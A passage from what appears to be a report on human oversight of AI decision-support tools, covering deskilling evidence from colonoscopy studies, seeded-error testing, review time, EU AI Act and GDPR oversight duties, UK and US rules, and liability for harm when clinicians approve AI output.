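Another result suggests causes other than lost skill. On days with AI in the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. If the software helped at all, workload, a difference in the patients or something else may have reduced detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous.

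### Newer evidence on lost skill

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres, so the study's percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

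| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill, but it doesn't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and improvement from ordinary practice over the months may have hidden a loss.

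The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors still used AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that abandons its tool than for one that uses it every day and expects doctors to catch the AI's errors.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is somewhat closer to that situation. It compared rooms with and without AI at one hospital over three years and found no decline in the rooms without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

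Experiments outside medicine show a clearer effect, but on simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked online participants to solve fraction problems, some with a chatbot that could supply the answers. Everyone worked on the final problems without the chatbot. In the better controlled of two such experiments, participants who had used it earlier solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. The session took about 15 minutes, so the difference probably reflects missed practice and less effort rather than the loss of an established skill. Participants who reported mainly asking for answers did worse (65%) than those who reported asking for hints (76%), but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between the two groups may explain the gap.

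Good results with a tool are weak evidence that people can manage without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that predictions based on people's performance on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they later did without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work or simulations with the AI turned off. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that the cases with and without AI should be comparable, because clinicians tend to get more AI support on harder cases. Regular practice without AI has not been proven to preserve skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there was no established solution.

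Seeded tests can detect a drop in the share of errors people correct, even when overall accuracy barely changes. If a tool is right 95% of the time and people go from correcting 60% of its errors to correcting 40%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Two rounds of 96 seeded errors, one before the drop and one after, would detect the drop in the correction rate about four times in five.

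### After a software update

An update to an AI tool can suddenly weaken the human check, even if it makes the tool more accurate. Staff who have used a tool for a year may know that it confuses shadows with cracks, and check accordingly. If the new version handles shadows well but misses cracks near bolts, their experience no longer helps and may lead them to look in the wrong places.

Suppose the old version of the tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and staff correct 60 of them, leaving 40. The new version makes only 60 errors, but most are unfamiliar and staff correct 12, leaving 48. The tool's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but final accuracy has fallen from 96.0% to 95.2%, assuming staff never reject a right answer.

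The deployer therefore needs more than the provider's statement that the new version is more accurate. Before switching, the deployer can run both versions on the same stored cases with known answers and list the cases that only the new version gets wrong. Staff can learn from these cases what to watch for, and similar cases can be used as seeded tests. The stored set has to be large. If a new kind of error affects 1 case in 500, a set of 1,000 cases has about a 14% chance of containing no examples of it.

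The organisation should also record which software version produced each output, and start a new series of tests after every update instead of adding to the old one. A changed alert threshold or a new camera can have the same effect as an update. Introducing any such change at one site first limits the damage if staff there start to miss more errors.

### How much time does a real check take?

The time allowed for each case determines what kind of check is possible, so an organisation that allows 12 seconds per case cannot expect the check a person could do in two minutes. In Singapore, the median reporting time for normal chest X-rays was 12 seconds with the AI tool and two minutes without it. For 1,000 outputs a day, 12 seconds each adds up to 3 hours and 20 minutes of work, and two minutes each adds up to more than 33 hours.

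The time people need to check AI output varies by task, but an organisation can test how much its own staff need. It could randomly give them 15 seconds, one minute or unlimited time for comparable cases with planted errors, and count how many errors they correct. If they correct 30% in 15 seconds, 60% in a minute and 62% without a limit, a minute is probably enough. The organisation can't learn this from ordinary time records, because people spend longer on harder cases and may still get more of them wrong.

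People also need breaks from checking. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners review X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how their performance changes over longer periods. In a study described by CASRA (2018), screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer forbidden items after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but then declined faster. A post that needs someone at the screen all day therefore needs at least two people who take turns.

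The tests take time as well. If two people each spend five minutes per case on 20 unflagged cases a day, they add 3 hours and 20 minutes of work, as much as reviewing 1,000 outputs at 12 seconds each. A business case for the tool should subtract this time from the promised savings. If an organisation does not have the time, it may be better for staff to check fewer cases properly and for the organisation to acknowledge openly that the software decides the rest.

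## When does the law treat a person's approval as a real decision?

An employer that allows 12 seconds per case can truthfully say that a person approved every outcome, but whether that approval counts depends on which law applies. The EU's AI Act requires tools that people can oversee and staff who are equipped to oversee them. Under European data protection law, the answer depends on how far the software's output determined the result. Under the US rule on clinical software, it depends on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. An organisation can therefore satisfy one of these rules and still break another.

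### Which tools are high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it belongs to a product regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex III list as exhaustive. It covers uses in eight areas, which include employment, law enforcement and essential services but not farming or product inspection.

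| Tool | Likely position under the AI Act | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Mastitis sensor, crop disease app | Not high-risk | – |
| Software that marks flaws in factory goods | Usually not high-risk | – |
| AI in a milking robot or sorting machine | Covered by machinery law instead | – |
| Safety component in road traffic or in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | High-risk (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
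| Alerts on emergency calls, ranking of emergency patients | High-risk (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical device that needs outside assessment, such as most mammogram software | High-risk (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |

The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the original deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027. The law left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

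The omnibus did move machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI do not apply, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Medical devices stayed where they were. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that device makers still face overlapping duties under the Act and medical device law.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of triage tools that closely match those in earlier sections. One is software that monitors an emergency call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening condition, much as the Copenhagen software did. Another ranks emergency department patients without assessing them clinically. A tool that does assess them clinically is more likely to be a medical device, in which case its provider and the hospital would have until August 2028 to comply.

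### Adding a person does not change the class

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by requiring a person to approve each output. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change.

A provider can claim an exemption for a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, checks past decisions for unusual patterns or prepares for a later assessment. Under the draft guidelines, scoring or ranking cases is more than a narrow procedural task, and recommending an answer in a specific case is more than preparation. A provider also cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour.

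A small change in what software does can make it high-risk. According to the European Commission, software that transcribes a panicked caller's words and picks out keywords is outside the emergency category. It becomes high-risk if it uses those keywords to classify how severe the emergency is, even though the call-taker still decides.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the exemption because providers assess their own systems and no authority reviews the assessment beforehand. A provider might describe a tool as mere support even though staff nearly always follow its output. The draft guidelines would make that harder for tools that recommend or rank, but they are not final, and providers would still judge their own systems.

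### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
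- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A triage tool might display the vital signs behind a ranking and let the nurse change the ranking with one click, while the provider gives the hospital instructions for training her.

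Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why it names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. The choice may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if people sometimes reject good advice. It could also encourage providers to cover a screen with warnings so that staff overrule the tool more often. The hospital and its patients would then suffer when staff rejected correct advice.

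### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. If the system helps make decisions about people in an Annex III area, the deployer must also tell those people that it uses the system. The deployer would therefore have to tell an emergency patient that AI helped to rank them.

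The deployer must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is enough for an emergency department to investigate last week's rankings. A breast screening service should keep its logs much longer, so that if a cancer surfaces two years later, the service can still trace what the software had shown.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that staff must catch. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. For triage rankings, the deployer must decide how many people and how much time it needs.

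### How could anyone prove that oversight failed?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual does not fulfil the provider's duty on automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think both provider and deployer should have to take measures that work. The text supports them on effectiveness, but it places the explicit duty on automation bias on the provider, while the deployer controls the workload that can cause the bias. The experiments described earlier also give little reason to expect a warning alone to be enough.

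Proving a breach would be difficult because one wrong approval rarely shows automation bias. A careful person might have made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the time stamps of decisions. A run of approvals at four-second intervals would suggest automation bias if the record for each case takes a minute to read. Slow approvals are weaker evidence of careful review, because the person may have spent the time on something else, such as a phone call.

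*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but finding out whether staff press it at the right moments requires counting the errors they correct, for example in test cases with deliberate errors. Laux and Ruschemeier think testing each oversight arrangement may be the gold standard, but doubt that legislators will require it for every high-risk system.

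Technical standards could settle what counts as a sufficient human check, since providers who follow the official ones are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. The others are still in development, so there is no official standard yet for a sufficient human check.

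### When the score is already the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The article protects people, so it does not cover a decision to treat a cow or reject a machine part.

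Under official guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human approval. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. An applicant whom a bank had refused credit asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it advised its clients, who made the decisions themselves.

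The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the referring German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. A narrower reading would have left a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could have denied making any decision and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

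The judgment matters for decision support because, as Laux and Ruschemeier read it, a decision can count as automated even if the responsible person has real power to decide otherwise, as long as the score was decisive. They conclude that a company can comply with the AI Act's oversight articles and still make automated decisions under the GDPR's Article 22. In 2021, before the judgment, the EU's data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The two views are compatible if "qualified" means that the overseer's own assessment regularly shapes the result.

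People often do best to follow a tool that is much more accurate than they are, but the more consistently they follow it, the stronger the argument that the tool has made the decision. A low override rate may therefore be good for accuracy and still cause Article 22 to apply. The organisation then needs one of the article's exceptions and suitable safeguards. Telling staff to override the tool more often for appearances would only add errors.

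### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK addresses token approval in statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify.

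The British test focuses on what the person contributed, while SCHUFA focuses on how much weight the score carried. The two will often give the same answer, but they could differ for a loan officer who spends 10 minutes on each application and still follows the score 99% of the time. A British court might find that involvement meaningful, whereas a court in the EU might find that the officer draws strongly on the score. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them.

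The UK now permits most automated decisions with significant effects, provided that people receive information about them, can contest them, and can obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. If a court finds a human check meaningless, the consequences are therefore more serious for a hospital than for an online shop.

### The American rule on clinical software

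In the United States, federal law decides which clinical software the FDA regulates as a medical device. Under a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
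2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation as a device. A tool that analyses mammograms or chest X-rays fails the first, so it stays regulated even if a radiologist reads every image and makes every decision. Explaining its results well may help it meet the fourth criterion, but it still fails the first.

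For other software, the fourth criterion is often the hardest to meet. The FDA advises developers to explain in plain language what data the software used, how it reached its recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The agency has also treated urgency as an obstacle, because someone who must act immediately may not have time to study the reasons for a recommendation.

The FDA's latest guidance, from January 2026, is more permissive than the 2022 version on one point. Previously, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA can change this enforcement policy without new legislation.

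The American test concerns what the software is designed to let a professional do. It doesn't establish whether a particular nurse read the explanation or how well a hospital uses the software, whether the software is unregulated or a cleared device.

### Sixty rankings an hour

Suppose an emergency department uses software that ranks patients by urgency from their complaint, age, medical history and vital signs. A nurse has to confirm 60 rankings an hour. She can change any of them, and the screen shows the main reasons for each.

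She has one hour for 60 patients, an average of one minute each. If a proper check of the record and the patient takes three minutes and a quick confirmation takes 20 seconds, she can make 15 proper checks and 45 quick confirmations. If the tool ranks six patients wrongly and she chooses whom to check at random, she will properly check only one or two of those six on average. She may do better by choosing patients who look ill or whose ranking seems odd, but the most important errors may not stand out in either way.

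From December 2027, the tool would be high-risk in the EU if it only sets priorities, and from August 2028 if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. The nurse's approval does not affect this. The provider may well satisfy Article 14, since the nurse can see the reasons and override the ranking. The hospital's position under Article 26 is weaker because it has given her authority but hardly any time to use it, and time is plausibly part of the "necessary support" that the article requires. No authority has set a maximum pace, so the hospital's best defence would be a test showing that nurses working at this speed catch an acceptable share of errors.

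Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the first issue is whether a place in the queue significantly affects the patient, which it very probably does for someone who may be seriously ill. The 15 patients whom the nurse examines get a human decision if she forms her own view. For the other 45, the ranking largely settles the order, so a court could well treat the ranking as the decision. That would extend SCHUFA beyond credit, and a court might distinguish a queue that staff constantly revise from a refused loan. If the court did not accept that distinction, the hospital would need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the software uses health data. Consent is an unconvincing basis when the patient is in pain and has nowhere else to go.

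The British test would probably separate the patients in the same way. A 20-second confirmation might still be meaningful if the nurse had just spoken to the patient, but not if she saw only a name and a colour. Her job title and her right to override would count for little if she had to work too fast to use that right.

In the United States, the software would probably be a regulated device, even though it analyses no images. This is because a nurse with a queue of urgent patients and one minute for each can hardly review the basis of every ranking. FDA clearance would not show that the hospital's pace is safe.

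Assigning three nurses to the same queue would allow three minutes per patient and greatly strengthen the hospital's case in the EU and the UK. If that costs too much, the hospital could have nurses check only some patients and openly treat the other rankings as automated. It would then need a legal basis for the automated rankings and a way for patients to request a human assessment.

### Do oversight rules protect flawed tools?

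Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that such policies can do harm. They assume people can provide this oversight, although the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. He also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty or controversial tool look acceptable without fixing it. Agencies and vendors can then adopt the tool with a false sense of security and point to the human overseer when the tool causes harm.

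The attitude that worries Green also exists outside government. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a person is there to review it. The hospital in the example could easily make this mistake. Because the nurse makes 60 confirmations an hour, its managers might buy a tool that they would never have allowed to rank patients alone.

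Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the tool. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

The best reply is that an oversight rule legitimises a flawed tool only if a human signature excuses the tool's defects, and under the AI Act it is not supposed to. Human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and the provider must still meet separate requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. Article 14 treats oversight as protection against the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. Human checkers can also stop some errors that nobody foresaw, so abolishing the oversight duty because they miss others would make some patients less safe.

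This reply answers Green's second objection better than his first. It shows that the law need not accept oversight as a substitute for a good tool, but it does not show that the oversight works. To establish that, regulators would have to require evidence from the people who will use the tool, at the pace they will work when using it. This is the part of Green's proposal that fits most easily into existing law. If the evidence showed that the nurses corrected too few errors, the hospital would have to slow the queue, get a better tool or stop using this one.

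## Who is liable when the final decision causes harm?

Oversight rules are meant to prevent harm. Once harm has occurred, courts use separate rules, most of them older than AI, to decide who owes the injured person compensation.

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist in England works for a company that reads X-rays for hospitals. A hospital sends her a chest X-ray on which its AI tool has marked nothing. She looks at it for 12 seconds and clears it. A year later, the patient learns that he has lung cancer, that it was already visible on the X-ray and that it has since spread. He could sue the radiologist, the reading company that employs her, the hospital that deploys the tool or the provider that developed it.

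### The radiologist and her employer

The claim against the radiologist would be for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. A wrong decision is not enough. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that English courts compare a doctor with an ordinary competent doctor in the same field. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. The House of Lords made clear in the 1997 Bolitho case that this opinion must also have a logical basis.

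The court would therefore hear from other radiologists whether 12 seconds is acceptable for an X-ray the tool left unmarked. Even if many work that fast, the judge could find the practice illogical, for instance if tests had shown that people reading at this pace rarely catch what the tool misses.

The patient must also show that the negligence more likely than not caused the harm. If a careful reader would have spotted this tumour only four times in ten, the claim would probably fail. People and tools tend to miss the same difficult cases, so this could be a common obstacle.

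If the radiologist was negligent, her employer is generally liable too, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) addresses how this applies to AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for staff who use the tool negligently. The Taskforce is an industry-led group and its statement does not bind the courts, but they are likely to consider it.

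### The hospital and the provider

The hospital could itself be negligent, for instance if it required staff to read X-rays faster than anyone properly could. It may also be liable without being negligent, because English law makes some duties non-delegable, including a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, so an organisation remains responsible for them whoever does the work. The Taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable if AI caused harm that this duty required it to prevent, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

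A hospital's settings can also contribute to an error. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) describes an American lawsuit, Lowe v. Cerner, about software for entering medical orders. A doctor ordered continuous monitoring of a patient's blood oxygen and meant it to begin that afternoon. She chose "once" and "daily" from the menus, so the software set the start for 10 a.m. the next day, as the hospital had configured it. The final approval screen showed the 10 a.m. start, and she approved the order. The doctor, the hospital and the software company had each contributed to the delay.

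The patient has no contract with the provider of the X-ray tool, but he could claim that the provider developed or tested the software negligently. One missed tumour would not prove this, because even a well-tested tool misses some. If the provider built its tool on another company's general-purpose model, suing that company would be harder still. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of such models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream.

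Under product liability, the patient would not have to prove negligence, but the current British law dates from 1987 and focuses on physical products. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes that the law include software and AI systems. The consultation runs from October 8, 2026 to January 14, 2027, and the Commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027.

Several defendants can be liable for the same harm. If the radiologist's haste and the hospital's settings each contributed to it, but neither was necessary or sufficient on its own, the patient may be unable to show that he would have been unharmed without one particular failing. In limited circumstances, English courts instead accept proof that a breach of duty "materially contributed" to the damage. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to AI.

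AJMC (2026) reports that US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI. Hospitals can also be liable, but no federal statute divides responsibility between the physician and the AI.

### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

The professional's legal risk depends on both the advice and what they did with it.

| | Professional follows the advice | Professional rejects the advice |
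|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Usually no harm, so no claim | Harm possible, and negligent if no responsible body of professional opinion would support rejecting it |
| Advice was wrong | Harm possible, and negligent if no responsible body of professional opinion would support following it | Usually no harm, so no claim |

In Berz's example of following wrong advice, a tool for detecting brain tumours early fails to flag one, and the doctor orders no further tests. If an official body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends the tool, relying on it is at first sight reasonable. Relying on it is harder to defend if the doctor used the tool for a purpose or a kind of patient it was not designed for, or ignored symptoms and test results that suggested a tumour.

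A doctor who rejects correct advice from an AI tool is not negligent just because the tool is more accurate on average. Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to follow a tool's recommendation only if the tool has regulatory approval, a professional or public body has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A doctor who then departs from the recommendation should have a clinical reason. Courts have not yet adopted this proposal for how they should apply existing law.

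The last condition rightly protects doctors from having to follow a number they cannot examine, but it is open to question. The experiments described earlier found that explanations often make advice more persuasive without helping people tell whether it is right. A heat map could therefore help create a legal duty to follow advice without making the doctor any better at spotting errors. Berz accepts that such aids can overwhelm doctors and wants them to show more useful information, such as whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

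### Why standard practice is the safest choice

Suppose a tool recommends a higher dose than usual for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the doctor follows it every time, 20 patients may suffer harm, and each can point out that the doctor departed from standard practice. If the doctor gives everyone the usual dose, 80 patients miss out on better treatment, but they would find it hard to sue because the doctor did what most colleagues would have done.

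The doctor is also fairly safe when the tool recommends the usual dose and the doctor gives it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes an analysis of American law that draws the same conclusion. Because the law protects physicians who follow the standard of care, the "safest" way for them to use AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway. According to the analysis, this encourages physicians to minimise the tool's value, since a better tool will sometimes recommend something different.

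This advantage of standard practice may not last. Under Bolitho, an English court can reject a professional consensus that has become illogical, perhaps because technology has improved. Berz notes that courts have already questioned failures to use available diagnostic technology. The Taskforce warns that professionals could be liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

One way to judge whether a precaution was reasonable comes from an American case of 1947. It is unreasonable to omit a precaution if:

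*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. If a second look at an unmarked X-ray costs £10 and prevents £100,000 of harm once in 2,000 cases, its average benefit is £50, so omitting it would be unreasonable. If it prevents that harm only once in 20,000 cases, its average benefit is £5, and omitting it may be acceptable.

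English courts weigh similar factors but do not use the formula as a legal test. Berz argues that the formula does not work for opaque AI because nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk for an individual patient. A good average can also hide worse results for patients who have rare conditions or belong to groups that were scarce in the training data. For these reasons, average accuracy should not be treated as decisive, but it is still some evidence of risk, and a hospital can get better evidence by measuring errors among its own patients.

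### When the records are missing

The patient may struggle to prove any of this if nobody recorded what the tool showed or why the radiologist disagreed with it. Courts sometimes infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen if people took proper care. That inference rarely helps in AI cases, because even validated tools make errors.

A court can hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. Berz cites Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet, in which an employer had failed to make the noise measurements that the law required, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably and treated the employer's arguments with scepticism. A court could respond similarly if a hospital had failed to keep records of its AI tool's output.

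When a case is important or the evidence conflicts, a professional can reduce this risk by noting why they accepted or rejected the recommendation. A note such as "marked area unchanged since 2022" takes a few seconds to write and gives a court a clinical reason to assess. A standard phrase pasted into every record would prove little.

### What have courts decided?

Few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Lawyers therefore rely partly on disputes about older software. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia) is a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision about a screening program that sorted test results into "normal" and "abnormal". The court did not describe the program as AI.

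Josh Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in 2015 after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software reported that his heart ultrasound measurements were normal. A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report. According to Josh's mother, a nurse practitioner then essentially told him that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later, and a private autopsy found a congenital heart condition. The doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Josh's death.

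HeartWise argued that its program only screened patients and that clinic staff had full discretion over treatment. The court upheld a ruling, made without a trial, in HeartWise's favour on the negligence claim brought by Josh's widow. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes the outcome to the software licence, which left final responsibility for interpreting scans with the clinic. The court had several reasons, so the licence alone may not have been enough.

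But the court allowed a fraud claim against HeartWise to continue, because there was substantial evidence that Josh had relied on the company's statements about its program. HeartWise had promised in a brochure that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors also continued, but only because nobody had properly presented them to the lower court. The decision therefore did not establish whether the clinic or its doctors had been negligent.

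### The EU's new rules on defective products

In the EU, a patient will often have a better chance of recovering money from the AI provider. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. Its recitals, or explanatory introduction, add that this includes AI systems that run in the cloud and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer.

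The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Many legal summaries say "after December 9" because the original text did, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An older tool can come under the new rules if its provider changes it substantially, for example through an update that gives it a new purpose and creates a new risk.

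A deployer is not normally liable under the directive, but a hospital counts as a tool's manufacturer if it develops the tool itself, or if it substantially modifies the tool outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Choosing among the settings the provider offers would probably not make a hospital the manufacturer.

The directive does not treat information as a product. Under the old rules, the EU Court of Justice held in 2021 that harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider might similarly argue that its tool only supplied wrong information. The patient's best answer would be that the fault lies in the software that produced the information, and the new directive covers software.

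### Can a farmer claim for a lost crop?

Only natural persons (people, not companies) have a right to compensation under the directive. Someone who legally takes over an injured person's claim, such as an heir or an insurer, can also bring it. The directive covers death, injury, the loss of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes, and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes.

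A farmer who loses a commercial wheat crop because of bad AI advice therefore cannot claim for it under the directive, even if the farmer is a sole owner and not a company. The same applies to a dairy cow that dies because a sensor failed to warn of mastitis. If a defective tool injured the farmer, the directive would cover the injury. It would also cover damage to a car that the farmer uses for both work and family trips.

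A loss of income without injury or property damage does not trigger liability under the directive either. A product is defective only if it is less safe than the public can rightly expect, so a tool that merely recommends an unprofitable spray may not be defective, even if it is a poor product. In all these cases, the farmer can still sue under a contract or under national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

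### Proving a defect

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. An X-ray tool with a sensitivity of 92% misses 8 of every 100 tumours, and one miss does not by itself make the tool defective. Evidence that the tool missed 20 in 100, or that it failed on a common scanner the provider should have tested, would help the patient's case.

Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe. Courts assessing safety must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. By the same reasoning, a patient could argue that a provider should have expected hurried staff to accept its tool's output too readily.

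If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if:

- the provider fails to disclose that evidence;
- the patient shows that the tool breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

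If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

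A missing log can be especially useful to the patient, because the court presumes that the tool was defective if the law required the tool to record its operation and it could not.

The patient has three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. This right normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. A hospital that keeps its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, may therefore delete them long before a patient sues.

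### Does a human decision break the causal link?

Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product's defect also caused the damage. In a patient's claim against the provider, the doctor is a third party. If a defective tool missed a tumour and the doctor carelessly relied on it, the provider would still owe the patient full compensation, even though the tool only advised and the doctor decided. The provider might then recover part of the cost from the hospital under national law.

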